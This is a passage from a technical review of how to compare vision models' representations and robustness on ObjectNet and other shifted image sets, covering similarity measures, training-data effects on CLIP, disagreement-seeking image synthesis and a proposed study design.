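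Similarity scores can depend on the number of items compared. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues kept the same 1,024 query items but enlarged the pool from which the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama could pick neighbours. When each model picked its 10 nearest neighbours, agreement fell from 0.135 in a pool of 1,024 to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. Both models may pick the same poor match from a small pool because there is nothing better. When the pool is larger, the vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

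This evidence is about agreement between vision and language models, and it does not show that agreement between two image classifiers would fall in the same way. Koepke and colleagues found that two DINOv2 models of different sizes agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 35% to 45% of images, whether the pool held a thousand images or a million. But these two models share a training method, so agreement between a ResNet and a transformer might be less stable.

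In a test on ImageNet with 49 images per class in the pool, DINOv2 returned a neighbour of the right class 46.1% of the time, and OpenLlama, working from detailed captions, did so 58.0% of the time. The two models returned the same item only about 11% of the time. This suggests that the score depends partly on how models arrange images within a class, which can differ even when a model groups images by class well. ObjectNet has about 160 images per class and the ImageNet validation set has 50, so neighbour scores from the two full sets might differ because of class size alone.

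### Whether the scores track behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity). Their tests mainly used BERT, a language model. They deleted directions from its final representation, starting with those along which the representation varied least, until its distance from the original was larger than the distance between two copies trained from different seeds.

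CKA passed that point only once 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a probe that judged whether film reviews were positive had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance passed it at about 85%, when the probe was still 70% accurate. A measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching directions in the two representations, reacted sooner but lacked specificity. It rated the seventh layers of two copies as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

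No measure predicted behaviour on shifted images well. Ding and colleagues trained 100 copies of a small ResNet and checked whether copies with less similar representations of ordinary CIFAR-10 images also differed more in accuracy on distorted ones. The rank correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Cui and colleagues got 0.139 for CKA in a similar test, and their pixel correction raised it only to 0.145.

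Results look better when the models differ more. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* compared 19 vision models on 20 image sets, including silhouettes and repainted ImageNet pictures. The researchers fitted linear readouts to the models' representations and checked whether models with similar representations also gave similar answers. The average correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes and 0.66 for CKA, but only 0.30 for linear mapping and 0.22 for CCA. Linear mapping is flexible enough to predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's. A perfect linear fit would mean that two networks hold the same information for a linear readout, but a high score short of that is weak evidence that they behave similarly.

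Some of the 19 models were untrained, which probably inflates the correlations of 0.70 and 0.66. Any measure that separates trained networks from untrained ones will correlate fairly well with behaviour across such a group, even if it can't rank the trained ones. The near-zero correlations among copies of one ResNet suggest that this limitation is real.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on image, language and graph networks, and none was best everywhere. On vision models, Jaccard similarity ranked first overall and CKA eighth. Jaccard similarity takes an image's neighbours in each of two networks and divides the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The table shows four of the measures on ResNet-18s trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The first two columns of results give correlations among copies that differ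 only in their seeds. The last two show how well each measure separates groups of networks that were trained differently, where 1 is perfect separation.

| Measure | Difference in accuracy | Difference in class probabilities | Reliance on a shortcut | Amount of data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
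| Linear mapping | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The shortcut test is the most relevant to ObjectNet. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial clue to the training images that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. They then compared the networks on test images where the clue was random. Similarity scores separated the networks almost perfectly by how reliable the clue had been in training. Scores on images that break a link seen in training can therefore show that networks learned to rely on different cues. In this test, however, the networks had the same architecture, and the difference came from their training data.

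Most of this validation concerns ranking model pairs on one image set at a time, so it doesn't show that a CKA of 0.6 means the same on ImageNet as on ObjectNet.

### A fair comparison of ImageNet and ObjectNet

Researchers who want to compare similarity scores from ImageNet and ObjectNet should first match the classes and the number of images per class. The ImageNet validation set has 5,650 images for the 113 shared classes, or 50 per class. Researchers could draw 50 per class from ObjectNet and repeat the draw several times to see how much the score varies. They should also choose which layers to compare in advance, since picking the best-matching layers separately on each set would add noise.

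Even with equal numbers of images, each pair of networks needs its own null distribution on each set. At 5,650 images, the formula for random entries gives a chance level of 0.27 for two ResNet-50s and 0.12 for two vision transformers with 768 entries each. Gröger and colleagues add that grouped images need restricted shuffles, so the researchers could also shuffle mugs only with other mugs and chairs only with other chairs. A score above that null distribution would show that two networks agree on which mugs are alike, not just that both can tell mugs from chairs. This matters because both networks recognise fewer objects on ObjectNet, which can weaken the grouping by class in both and lower the ordinary score.

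Several measures are better than one because each can miss differences that another detects. If Procrustes similarity falls on ObjectNet but neighbour agreement doesn't, the networks probably differ more in the distances between images but still place the same images close together. If only CKA stays high, the networks may differ in the smaller directions of variation, which affect CKA less than the largest ones.

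Finally, the comparison needs the seed baseline on both sets. The same-architecture pairs and the mixed pair would receive the same images, so most effects of the images should appear in every pair. An extra drop in the mixed pair would be evidence that the shift makes the architectures differ more. Whether there is an extra drop can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the same-architecture pairs fall from 0.80 to 0.48 and the mixed pair from 0.50 to 0.30, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, but every pair has lost 40% of its score. Researchers should report both measures and be cautious if they lead to different conclusions.

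## Whether architecture, objective or training data causes the differences

After all these checks, a ResNet and an image-text transformer may still differ more on ObjectNet than two copies of the same network do. That difference could come from their training images, in which case it would not be a difference in inductive bias as defined here.

Published models rarely show whether architecture, objective or training data causes a difference, because their makers usually change several things at once, as OpenAI did with CLIP. Comparisons of architectures often have the same problem. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) criticises an earlier study for comparing transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K with convolutional networks trained from scratch on the usual 1,000 classes. Training length and augmentation vary too. Augmentation counts as data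 here because it changes the images a network trains on.

To separate the effects of architecture, objective and training data, researchers have to train new models and change one factor at a time. Adding more published models to the comparison doesn't help much. If every model that learned from captions also learned from web images, statistical analysis can't separate the effects of the two.

### Five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness

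Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. These were the number of training images, where the images came from, learning from text, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive objective, which moves matching pairs closer together and other pairs apart. The paper left out architecture because the original CLIP paper had already found that it didn't affect the robustness of CLIP models.

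They ruled out the number of images as a cause without a new experiment, because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had already found that it doesn't affect effective robustness.

To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 training images back to their original titles, descriptions and tags. This text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on the captions and the same image network on the class labels. They also trained some networks on only part of the collection, which allows comparisons between networks of similar ImageNet accuracy.

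| What the network learned from | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| Class labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Class labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| "A photo of a" plus the class name, all images | 50.5% | 13.9% | 7.5% |
| Class labels, all images | 48.7% | 15.8% | 10.8% |

The network trained on captions did slightly better on ObjectNet than the two label-trained networks closest to it in ImageNet accuracy, but worse on sketches. A network trained with the same contrastive objective, but with a stock phrase in place of the captions, did worse than its label-trained counterpart on both sets. Learning from text therefore gave no consistent advantage, and none of these networks was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models.

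The caption-trained networks used a different optimiser and went through the images 32 times rather than 90, so Fang and colleagues are not quite right that any differences in this experiment come solely from the objective. But the optimiser is also part of inductive bias, so the result suggests that the objective and optimiser together have little effect on ObjectNet accuracy. The networks were weak, and stronger ones might behave differently.

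A second experiment used YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. CLIP models trained on YFCC do show extra robustness. The researchers took a vision transformer already trained on about 15 million of these images without text, then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. Text was used only to label the images, through a simple search for class names. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

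The group also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names with a trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Several contrastive methods trained only on ImageNet images showed little or no effective robustness. The non-contrastive masked autoencoder (MAE) showed somewhat more, though still much less than CLIP, and the paper does not establish why. The training objective may therefore have some effect even when the training images stay the same.

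Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness. The experiments support this well but don't show which properties of those images help.

### Removing the images most like the test

One possible explanation is that web collections contain pictures very similar to those in the shifted sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of web images with text. They removed near-copies within the collection, leaving about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images.

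The researchers measured how similar two images were by the cosine similarity between their representations in a CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. This left LAION with no closer matches to the test set than ImageNet has. They then trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

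| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% |

Removing training images that resembled ObjectNet hardly changed accuracy on ObjectNet. In a second version of the experiment, without the added ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.8%, but it fell by about as much when the researchers instead removed images resembling sketches or the ImageNet validation set. The two-point loss therefore probably reflects random variation between training runs rather than the absence of ObjectNet-like images.

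The researchers also searched LAION for near-duplicates of test images. They found matches for 1,553 of the 50,889 sketches but none of the 18,574 ObjectNet photographs. This partly addresses the worry about contamination for models trained on LAION, but not for models trained on other image collections.

In the same paper, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 scores 77.2% on ImageNet and 36.6% on ObjectNet, while a CLIP model trained on LAION scores 62.1% and 44.8%. Close matches between training and test images can't explain much of CLIP's lead on ObjectNet, because ObjectNet was already about as similar to ImageNet as to LAION and there were few close matches to remove.

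Images below the similarity cut-off may still matter. After pruning, LAION had about 1.6 million images whose similarity to an ObjectNet photograph was at least 90% of the cut-off, while ImageNet had about 52,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the number and variety of these images to explain much of CLIP's performance. Number alone probably doesn't explain it, because training on a random subset of a collection also reduces the number of such images without changing effective robustness. Variety is a more plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

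### Removing every drawing

Deleting the training images closest to a sketch of a dog still leaves many other sketches, such as those of cats. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that at least 6.4% of the pruned LAION images were still "renditions", such as drawings, paintings and graphics, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

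The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They required 98% of the images the classifiers selected to be correct, so they discarded many doubtful cases. This produced sets of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They trained the same CLIP architecture in the same way on sets of 57 million images that differed in the kinds of images they contained. They also removed stray images from the test sets.

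| 57 million training images | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no drawings. The architecture, objective, optimiser and number of training images were the same in every row, so the gap of more than 20 points came only from the kind of training image. If the first and third of these models disagree about a sketch, we can't attribute the disagreement to inductive bias.

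The result is different for ObjectNet, which the researchers average with ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. On that average, the models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION images. CLIP therefore doesn't need drawings to learn whatever helps it with photographs of this kind. It may learn this from photographs of objects in unusual rooms and poses, which the filter kept.

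A similar experiment for ObjectNet would remove all training photographs of objects in unusual poses. That would be harder, because whether a pose is unusual depends on the object. Lying on its side is normal for a hammer but not for a chair. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of image, but acknowledge that some shifts will be hard to define well enough to train a classifier.

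### Transformers and convolutional networks with matched training

Researchers need to hold the data and training recipe fixed to isolate the effect of architecture. Bai and colleagues did this in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), which compared the vision transformer DeiT with ResNet-50. They argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because the training data, model sizes and training methods differed.

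Convolutional networks trained with transformers' recipes withstood adversarial attacks about as well as transformers, which had been thought more robust. This was true both of attacks that alter the whole image slightly and of those that insert a patch. Transformers still did better on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and repainted ImageNet pictures, which Bai and colleagues attribute to self-attention. The ImageNet-A result is the weakest evidence for this because that set is biased against ResNet-50.

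Using the same training recipe for every model can favour one architecture over another. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* objects that Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's training from 300 passes through the images to 100 and removed some of its augmentation and regularisation, which made it perform much worse than usual. The paper instead compares models trained with their standard recipes. That is a sensible way to choose a model for practical use, but it can't show whether the architecture or the recipe caused a difference.

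*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) instead trained every model with the full 300-pass DeiT recipe. The small DeiT was still much more robust than ResNet-50. Replacing ResNet's ordinary convolutions with depth-wise ones, which filter each channel separately, raised its accuracy on normal images to DeiT's level but left it significantly less robust than DeiT. The transformer's robustness advantage over ResNet-50 therefore appears under both a shortened recipe and a long one designed for transformers.

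That doesn't show that self-attention is better than convolution in general, because ResNet-50 and DeiT differ in many other details. In the comparison by Vishniakov and colleagues, the convolutional ConvNeXt also did about as well as a transformer on the usual shifted sets and better on enlarged photographs. Architecture seems to affect performance on particular kinds of image, but neither type of model is consistently better.

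None of this settles the case of ObjectNet, because the advantage that Bai and colleagues attribute to self-attention concerns other shifts.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Researchers can also fix the architecture and vary the training. Gavrikov and Keuper did this with their 48 ResNet-50s, none of which were trained on images from outside ImageNet. The networks differed in augmentation, objective and training recipe, and many were trained on adversarial examples. Gavrikov and Keuper tested whether a measured preference, such as using shape rather than texture, predicts how well a network generalises.

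Besides shape preference, the study measured how well each network recognised images that kept only coarse or only fine detail. It also measured the critical band, the range of detail sizes at which added noise disrupts recognition most. In people this band is about one octave wide, so its finest detail is about twice as fine as its coarsest. Networks typically have a wider band, so noise that people can ignore still disrupts the networks.

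None of these measurements predicted accuracy on all four groups of tests: ordinary ImageNet-style photographs, distorted or difficult photographs, artistic renditions, and adversarial attacks.

- Networks with a stronger preference for shape did worse on ordinary photographs. Leaving aside the adversarially trained ones, shape preference had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on renditions and no significant correlation with the other groups.
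- Good recognition from coarse detail went with resistance to adversarial attacks, but not with accuracy on the other tests.
- Networks that could use fine detail did better on everything except adversarial attacks. The gains levelled off, however, and even the best network recognised only about 9% of images from fine detail alone.
- A narrower critical band tended to accompany better generalisation, except against adversarial attacks, but there were many exceptions. The position of the band had no correlation with any group of tests.

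Many correlations reported in earlier studies disappeared when the models compared had the same architecture. If transformers rely more on shape and are also more accurate on noisy images, a mixed group of models will show a correlation between the two even if relying on shape doesn't help with noise. Pooling models trained by different methods can mislead in the same way, and the adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a better predictor, with an average correlation of 0.79 with results on the other tests, excluding repainted pictures and adversarial attacks.

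This weakens any inference from a measured bias to accuracy on ObjectNet, which was not among the tests. A shape share of 40% rather than 20% gives little reason to expect a higher ObjectNet score, because the same preference went with better results on some tests and worse results on others. The study doesn't rule out an effect from these biases. Several may act together, and a bias can change which photographs a network gets wrong without changing how many.

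The amount of training data doesn't determine these biases either. Gavrikov and Keuper cite two studies, including Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 comparison of networks with people, in which more training data went with a stronger preference for shape and better generalisation. But they also found that a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs had a shape share of 21%, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, although it generally performed better. Tuli and colleagues found that a stronger preference for shape doesn't always make a network's errors more human-like.

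### Shared images and shared labels

Training data could also affect how similarly two networks represent an image. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-18s on small images and varied how many training images the two networks shared. They used ten pairs at each level of overlap and compared the representations with CKA.

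On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the fitted line was

CKA = 0.45 + 0.12 × share of training images in common.

Two networks with no training images in common therefore had a CKA of about 0.45, and two trained on the same images had a CKA of about 0.57. A reduced version of ImageNet gave the same slope. On unfamiliar images of handwritten digits and house numbers, the slopes were smaller and the results were much more scattered.

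Sharing training images had a real but modest effect, and even networks trained on exactly the same images were far from identical. Fang and colleagues found large effects of data on CLIP, but they changed the source of the images, whereas here both networks' images always came from the same source. This may explain the different results if networks learn much the same things from two separate samples of web photographs, but different things from web photographs and ImageNet photographs.

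The labels had a larger effect. The group made 800,000 images that each combined a geometric shape, a digit and a colour, and trained both networks in each pair on the same images. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, their CKA was close to zero. It was about 0.33 when each learned two attributes and they had one in common, and about 0.65 when both learned all three. Part of this rise may come from the more detailed labels rather than the overlap, because networks that tell 800 combinations apart must retain more about each image than networks that name one of eight shapes.

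Labels can be classed as data or as part of the objective. In the narrow sense used here they are data, since training minimised the same kind of error throughout. But like an objective, they also determine which images a network has to distinguish, and on what basis. A model trained on captions and one trained on class names may therefore represent the same photograph differently even if they share every training image. Whether that counts as inductive bias is partly a matter of definition. Li and colleagues compared only small networks of the same architecture, so their results don't show how large these effects are compared with those of changing the architecture.

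### How much is left for inductive bias

Attributing a single percentage of the difference between two models to architecture would be misleading, because architecture and data can interact. Suppose a ResNet scores 30% on a shifted set after training on ImageNet and 50% after training on web images, while a transformer scores 35% and 60%. The ImageNet-trained ResNet and the web-trained transformer differ by 30 points. Changing the architecture first adds 5 points, but changing it after the data adds 10, so architecture accounts for a sixth or a third of the difference depending on the order.

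Even so, the experiments suggest that when an image-text model beats an ImageNet classifier on ObjectNet, most of the advantage probably comes from the training images. The LAION model beat the ResNet-101 by eight points there, despite being much less accurate on ImageNet. Learning from captions instead of labels on the same images changed ObjectNet accuracy by only about two points, and sometimes lowered it.

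Inductive bias can explain more of the difference between two models when both were trained only on ImageNet with the same recipe, because the training data can't be the cause. The best example is DeiT's advantage over ResNet-50 on some shifted image sets, though researchers don't yet know which part of DeiT's design produces it.

These estimates concern accuracy, and two models with equal effective robustness can still fail on different photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues examined this on ImageNet and found that training data again mattered most, but that objective and architecture each had a larger effect than the random seed.

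## Choosing images that can tell two models apart

Many photographs in a fixed test set are too easy or too hard to reveal how two models differ. Researchers can instead search for images on which the two models give different answers, or make such images from scratch.

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) created images from scratch that networks classify differently, to find out which networks recognise objects most like people do. Accuracy on ordinary images can't show this, because a network may rely on a shortcut that people would never use, such as the traces that different cameras leave. But if one network detects only a 3 in an image and another detects only a 7, at least one of them must differ from people's judgments.

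### Images made to split two models

For models A and B and the digits 7 and 3, Golan and colleagues score an image by

controversiality = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) },

where p_A(7) is A's probability that the image contains a 7. The models rate each digit separately, so they can report both digits or neither. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.2 for a 3, while B gives 0.1 and 0.85. The four terms are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. Because the score is the smallest term, it is high only when both models are confident and contradict each other.

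The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score, which doesn't require a correct label. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75, and for some pairs of models and digits they found none.

Their first experiment compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits. Most were discriminative models, which learn only to map images to labels. A few were generative models, which learn what images of each digit look like and choose the digit that best accounts for a new image. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, estimating the probability that each of the ten digits was present. The researchers then correlated each model's probabilities with each person's.

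A generative network called Analysis by Synthesis predicted people's ratings best. Images chosen to make two discriminative networks disagree mostly looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both networks. In images chosen to make a discriminative and a generative network disagree, people could nearly always read a digit, and it matched the generative network's classification.

The second experiment used seven models of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and 60 people. JEM-20, which learns both to classify images and to model what they look like, performed best. It has the same architecture as one of the discriminative networks, which suggests that its advantage comes from the training objective. But JEM-20 also refines its input in 20 steps before classifying it, and this may also contribute.

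The rankings changed on ordinary images, where discriminative models predicted people's ratings of digits better than the generative ones did, and a discriminative VGG-16 was best on CIFAR-10 photographs. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

Golan and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each model and acknowledge that a copy may have its own quirks. A search that can change every pixel could probably also find images on which two separately trained copies of the same network disagree. To show that an image exposes a difference in design, researchers would have to make it with one copy of each model and then test it on new copies.

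### Realistic images from a diffusion model

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, search for disagreements between ImageNet classifiers, but only among images that the text-to-image program Stable Diffusion can produce. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. For two classifiers f and g and a class y, the method looks for an image x that maximises

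p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x),

so that f is confident of the class and g is not.

The search begins with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. The program generates a picture, then calculates how to change the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt to widen the gap between the classifiers. It does this 15 times, each time averaging the result over 16 randomly cropped and slightly noisy copies of the picture. The averaging discourages faint pixel patterns that fool a classifier without changing what people see.

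In one test, f and g were both small vision transformers, but only f was trained to resist adversarial examples. The resulting pictures kept the objects' shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and g assigned them no confidence. Since the networks were the same type and size, their training must account for most of this difference.

Augustin and colleagues also compared a vision transformer (ViT-B) with a convolutional ConvNeXt-B. For three classes, they describe one picture that favours each network.

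| Class | Only the ConvNeXt is confident | Only the transformer is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | A painting with prominent blossoms | A realistic picture without blossoms |
| Shower curtain | Colourful curtains | Grey curtains |
| Tabby cat | A more distant view with no visible eyes | A close-up of a face with large green eyes |

For a fourth class, the search produced images of empty wine glasses, which the ConvNeXt classified as "goblet" and the transformer as "red wine". Both labels were wrong, because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass.

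### General difference or corner case

The search looks for the largest disagreements between the two networks, so finding them doesn't show how common they are. It could produce many examples even if the networks differed on only one photograph in a million. The pictures of vases and cats are therefore best treated as hypotheses. To test the one about tabby cats, researchers could collect several hundred real photographs, half of them close-ups, and check whether new copies of both networks disagree on them in the same way.

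Augustin and colleagues ran a similar search on CLIP and found that it labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge", a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", and a picture of a bar in outer space "space bar". They then looked for real examples in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and found many of the bridge and spoon errors but only a few of the space bar error. The ConvNeXt used for comparison made the same error on some real images of waffles, so that error was not unique to CLIP.

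The bridge error is common enough to affect an ordinary test score. CLIP labelled seven of ImageNet's 50 validation images of viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge". The space bar error looks like a corner case. A single search can evidently find both common and rare errors, and we can tell them apart only by counting how often each occurs on real photographs.

When Augustin and colleagues replaced the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer, the search found much the same errors, so these images reflect how CLIP behaves rather than a difference between two architectures. The researchers attribute the errors to the way CLIP encodes class names of several words. If so, the fault is in the readout, and CLIP may represent the bridges themselves well.

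### Scoring each image by how much models disperse

Instead of making new images, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, score existing ones. They take several vision models' representations of the same images, scale them to the same overall size, and rotate them to match a shared consensus as closely as possible. An image's dispersion is then

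dispersion(j) = average over models i of ‖ x_ij T_i − c_j ‖,

where x_ij is model i's vector for image j, T_i is that model's rotation and c_j is the consensus vector for the image. Like the Procrustes measure, the method allows only rotations and reflections.

Hosseini and colleagues used four large vision transformers (a masked autoencoder, DINOv2, CLIP, and a CLIP model further trained on ImageNet labels) to score 1,024 Wikipedia images for dispersion. They then compared each vision model's representations of the images with language models' representations of the captions. Alignment between vision and language models was up to twice as high on low-dispersion images as on random or high-dispersion images. Removing the most dispersed quarter of the images also raised alignment, and removing the least dispersed quarter lowered it.

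Again, this result is about vision and language models rather than pairs of image classifiers. The score may also partly reflect how unusual an image is. Each model's vectors are scaled together, so an image far from the average has a longer vector, which can lie farther from the consensus.

A supplementary test is more useful for comparing classifiers. The researchers calculated dispersion from three models and checked whether it predicted how far the fourth would be from their consensus. The correlation was positive every time, ranging from 0.21 for DINOv2 to 0.43 for CLIP. Some images therefore tend to divide even models that weren't used to choose them, but the correlations are modest. When squared, they show that dispersion explains between 4% and 18% of the variation. CLIP's correlation may be higher partly because one of the other three models was also a CLIP model.

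### Checking whether an analysis finds the right model

Well-chosen images don't help if the analysis can't distinguish the models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this with model recovery, in which researchers generate data from a known model and check whether their analysis identifies it.

The researchers simulated data from a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. They first fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models to best predict millions of real human choices, and adjusted the randomness of the models' answers to match people's. They then used one model to generate artificial choices and fitted all 20, including the generator, to those choices from scratch. They counted the generator as recovered if it predicted new artificial choices better than the other 19 models did. Guessing would identify the generator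 5% of the time.

| What the analysis had to identify | Artificial choices used for fitting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One model out of 20 | A few thousand | Below 20% |
| One model out of 20 | 100,000 | Below 50% |
| One model out of 20 | 4.2 million | Below 80% |
| One model out of 30 | 4.2 million | About 70% |
| The generator's type of training objective | 4.2 million | 73.7% |
| Whether the generator was convolutional or a transformer | 4.2 million | 70.3% |

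Guessing between two types would be right about half the time, so the result in the last row is disappointing. Some errors were also systematic. The analysis repeatedly attributed data from other models to a CLIP version of ResNet-50.

Flexible fitting hides differences between models because it makes them more alike, as the same study's tables of distances showed. For a network with 2,048 features, the transformation has about 4.2 million adjustable parameters. The networks whose representations the transformation changed most were generally the hardest to recover. Cutting every model to 500 features, so that all had the same number of adjustable parameters, did not improve recovery. Less flexible fits identified the generator more often but predicted real people less well.

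The percentages depend on this task and this group of models, so they don't carry over to ObjectNet. But the problem could arise there if researchers fitted a new readout to each network before comparing them. The study recommends using shifted images, or images chosen to make the models disagree, and checking recovery by simulation before trusting a comparison.

### Comparing errors one factor at a time

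Two models with the same total score can have different weaknesses. Barbu and colleagues recorded the room, rotation and camera position requested for every ObjectNet photograph, so researchers can compare how much each factor lowers each model's score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Upright objects | 70% | 60% |
| Objects in other poses | 40% | 50% |
| All objects | 55% | 55% |
| Loss from unusual poses | 30 points | 10 points |

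The two models have the same total accuracy, but unusual poses lower model A's accuracy by 20 points more than model B's. ObjectNet assigns rooms and camera positions at random, so their mix should be similar in both groups of photographs and can't easily explain the difference. If the models' total accuracies differ, researchers should compare changes in the odds of a right answer as well as changes in points. They should also define the groups before seeing the results, so that luck doesn't inflate the gaps.

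A difference in results between rooms could come from neighbouring objects rather than the background itself, since kitchens, for example, may be more cluttered than bedrooms. Repeating the analysis using only the part of each image inside the boxes that Borji drew around the objects would help to separate these two explanations.

Facebook Research's *Understanding model mistakes with human annotations of ImageNet* presents similar labels for ImageNet's validation images, with annotators marking sixteen factors, including pose, size, colour and lighting. Across 2,200 models, the kinds of failure were consistent regardless of architecture, learning method or training procedure. This supports the view that models share most of their weaknesses, at least on familiar images. However, randomly altering the colours of training images made models more robust to colour and brightness but less robust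 to pose.

Computer graphics allow researchers to vary one factor, such as orientation, with exact control. *Objaverse* (2022), a collection of 3D objects, includes a test that shows each object from 12 random orientations against the same plain background. The paper reports how often CLIP models name an object correctly from a random orientation and how often they do so from at least one of the 12. It cites the large gap between these figures as evidence that the models rely too much on standard views. But 12 attempts raise the second figure even if orientation doesn't matter. A model that was right on 30% of views at random would succeed at least once for 98.6% of objects. Comparing two models on the same fixed orientations avoids this problem. Rendered objects may still look unlike photographs, so researchers need to confirm any difference with real objects.

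### A study of two models on ObjectNet

Suppose researchers want to know whether ObjectNet reveals different inductive biases in a ResNet and a vision transformer of similar size. They train ten copies of each on ImageNet, using the same images and augmentation but different seeds. They adjust the length of training until the two architectures' average accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point on ImageNet validation images from the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. If one architecture is more accurate on ObjectNet, they repeat the analysis using earlier checkpoints of that architecture whose ObjectNet accuracy matches the other's.

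Five copies of each architecture are used to select the images, and the other five are tested on them. One list contains ObjectNet photographs that at least four of the five ResNets used for selection classify correctly and at most one of the five transformers does. A second list contains photographs with the reverse result. Testing new copies is essential because some photographs would land on each list by chance. If every copy had an even chance of classifying each of 5,000 photographs correctly, about 176 would land on each list. The new ResNets and new transformers would both score about 50% on those photographs.

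The selected images show how the models differ, but not how often. To measure the frequency, the researchers calculate κ on all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and on the matching ImageNet images. The test copies form 20 pairs with the same architecture, which serve as the seed baseline, and 25 mixed pairs.

The researchers next compare the models by room, camera position and pose, again on the full set. Each room has about 4,600 photographs. If only one of two models, a ResNet and a transformer, is right on 30% of them, the difference between their accuracy gaps in two rooms has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The researchers can check this by simulation. They take two ResNets trained with different seeds, change enough of one network's right answers in kitchens to wrong ones to lower its accuracy there by three points, and see how often the analysis detects the change. Given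 that margin of error, it should detect the change about three times in four.

The three readings predict different results.

| Result | Inductive bias | Robustness | Image difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New copies on the two lists | Each architecture keeps its lead on its own list | Only the stronger architecture keeps a clear lead | Both leads mostly disappear |
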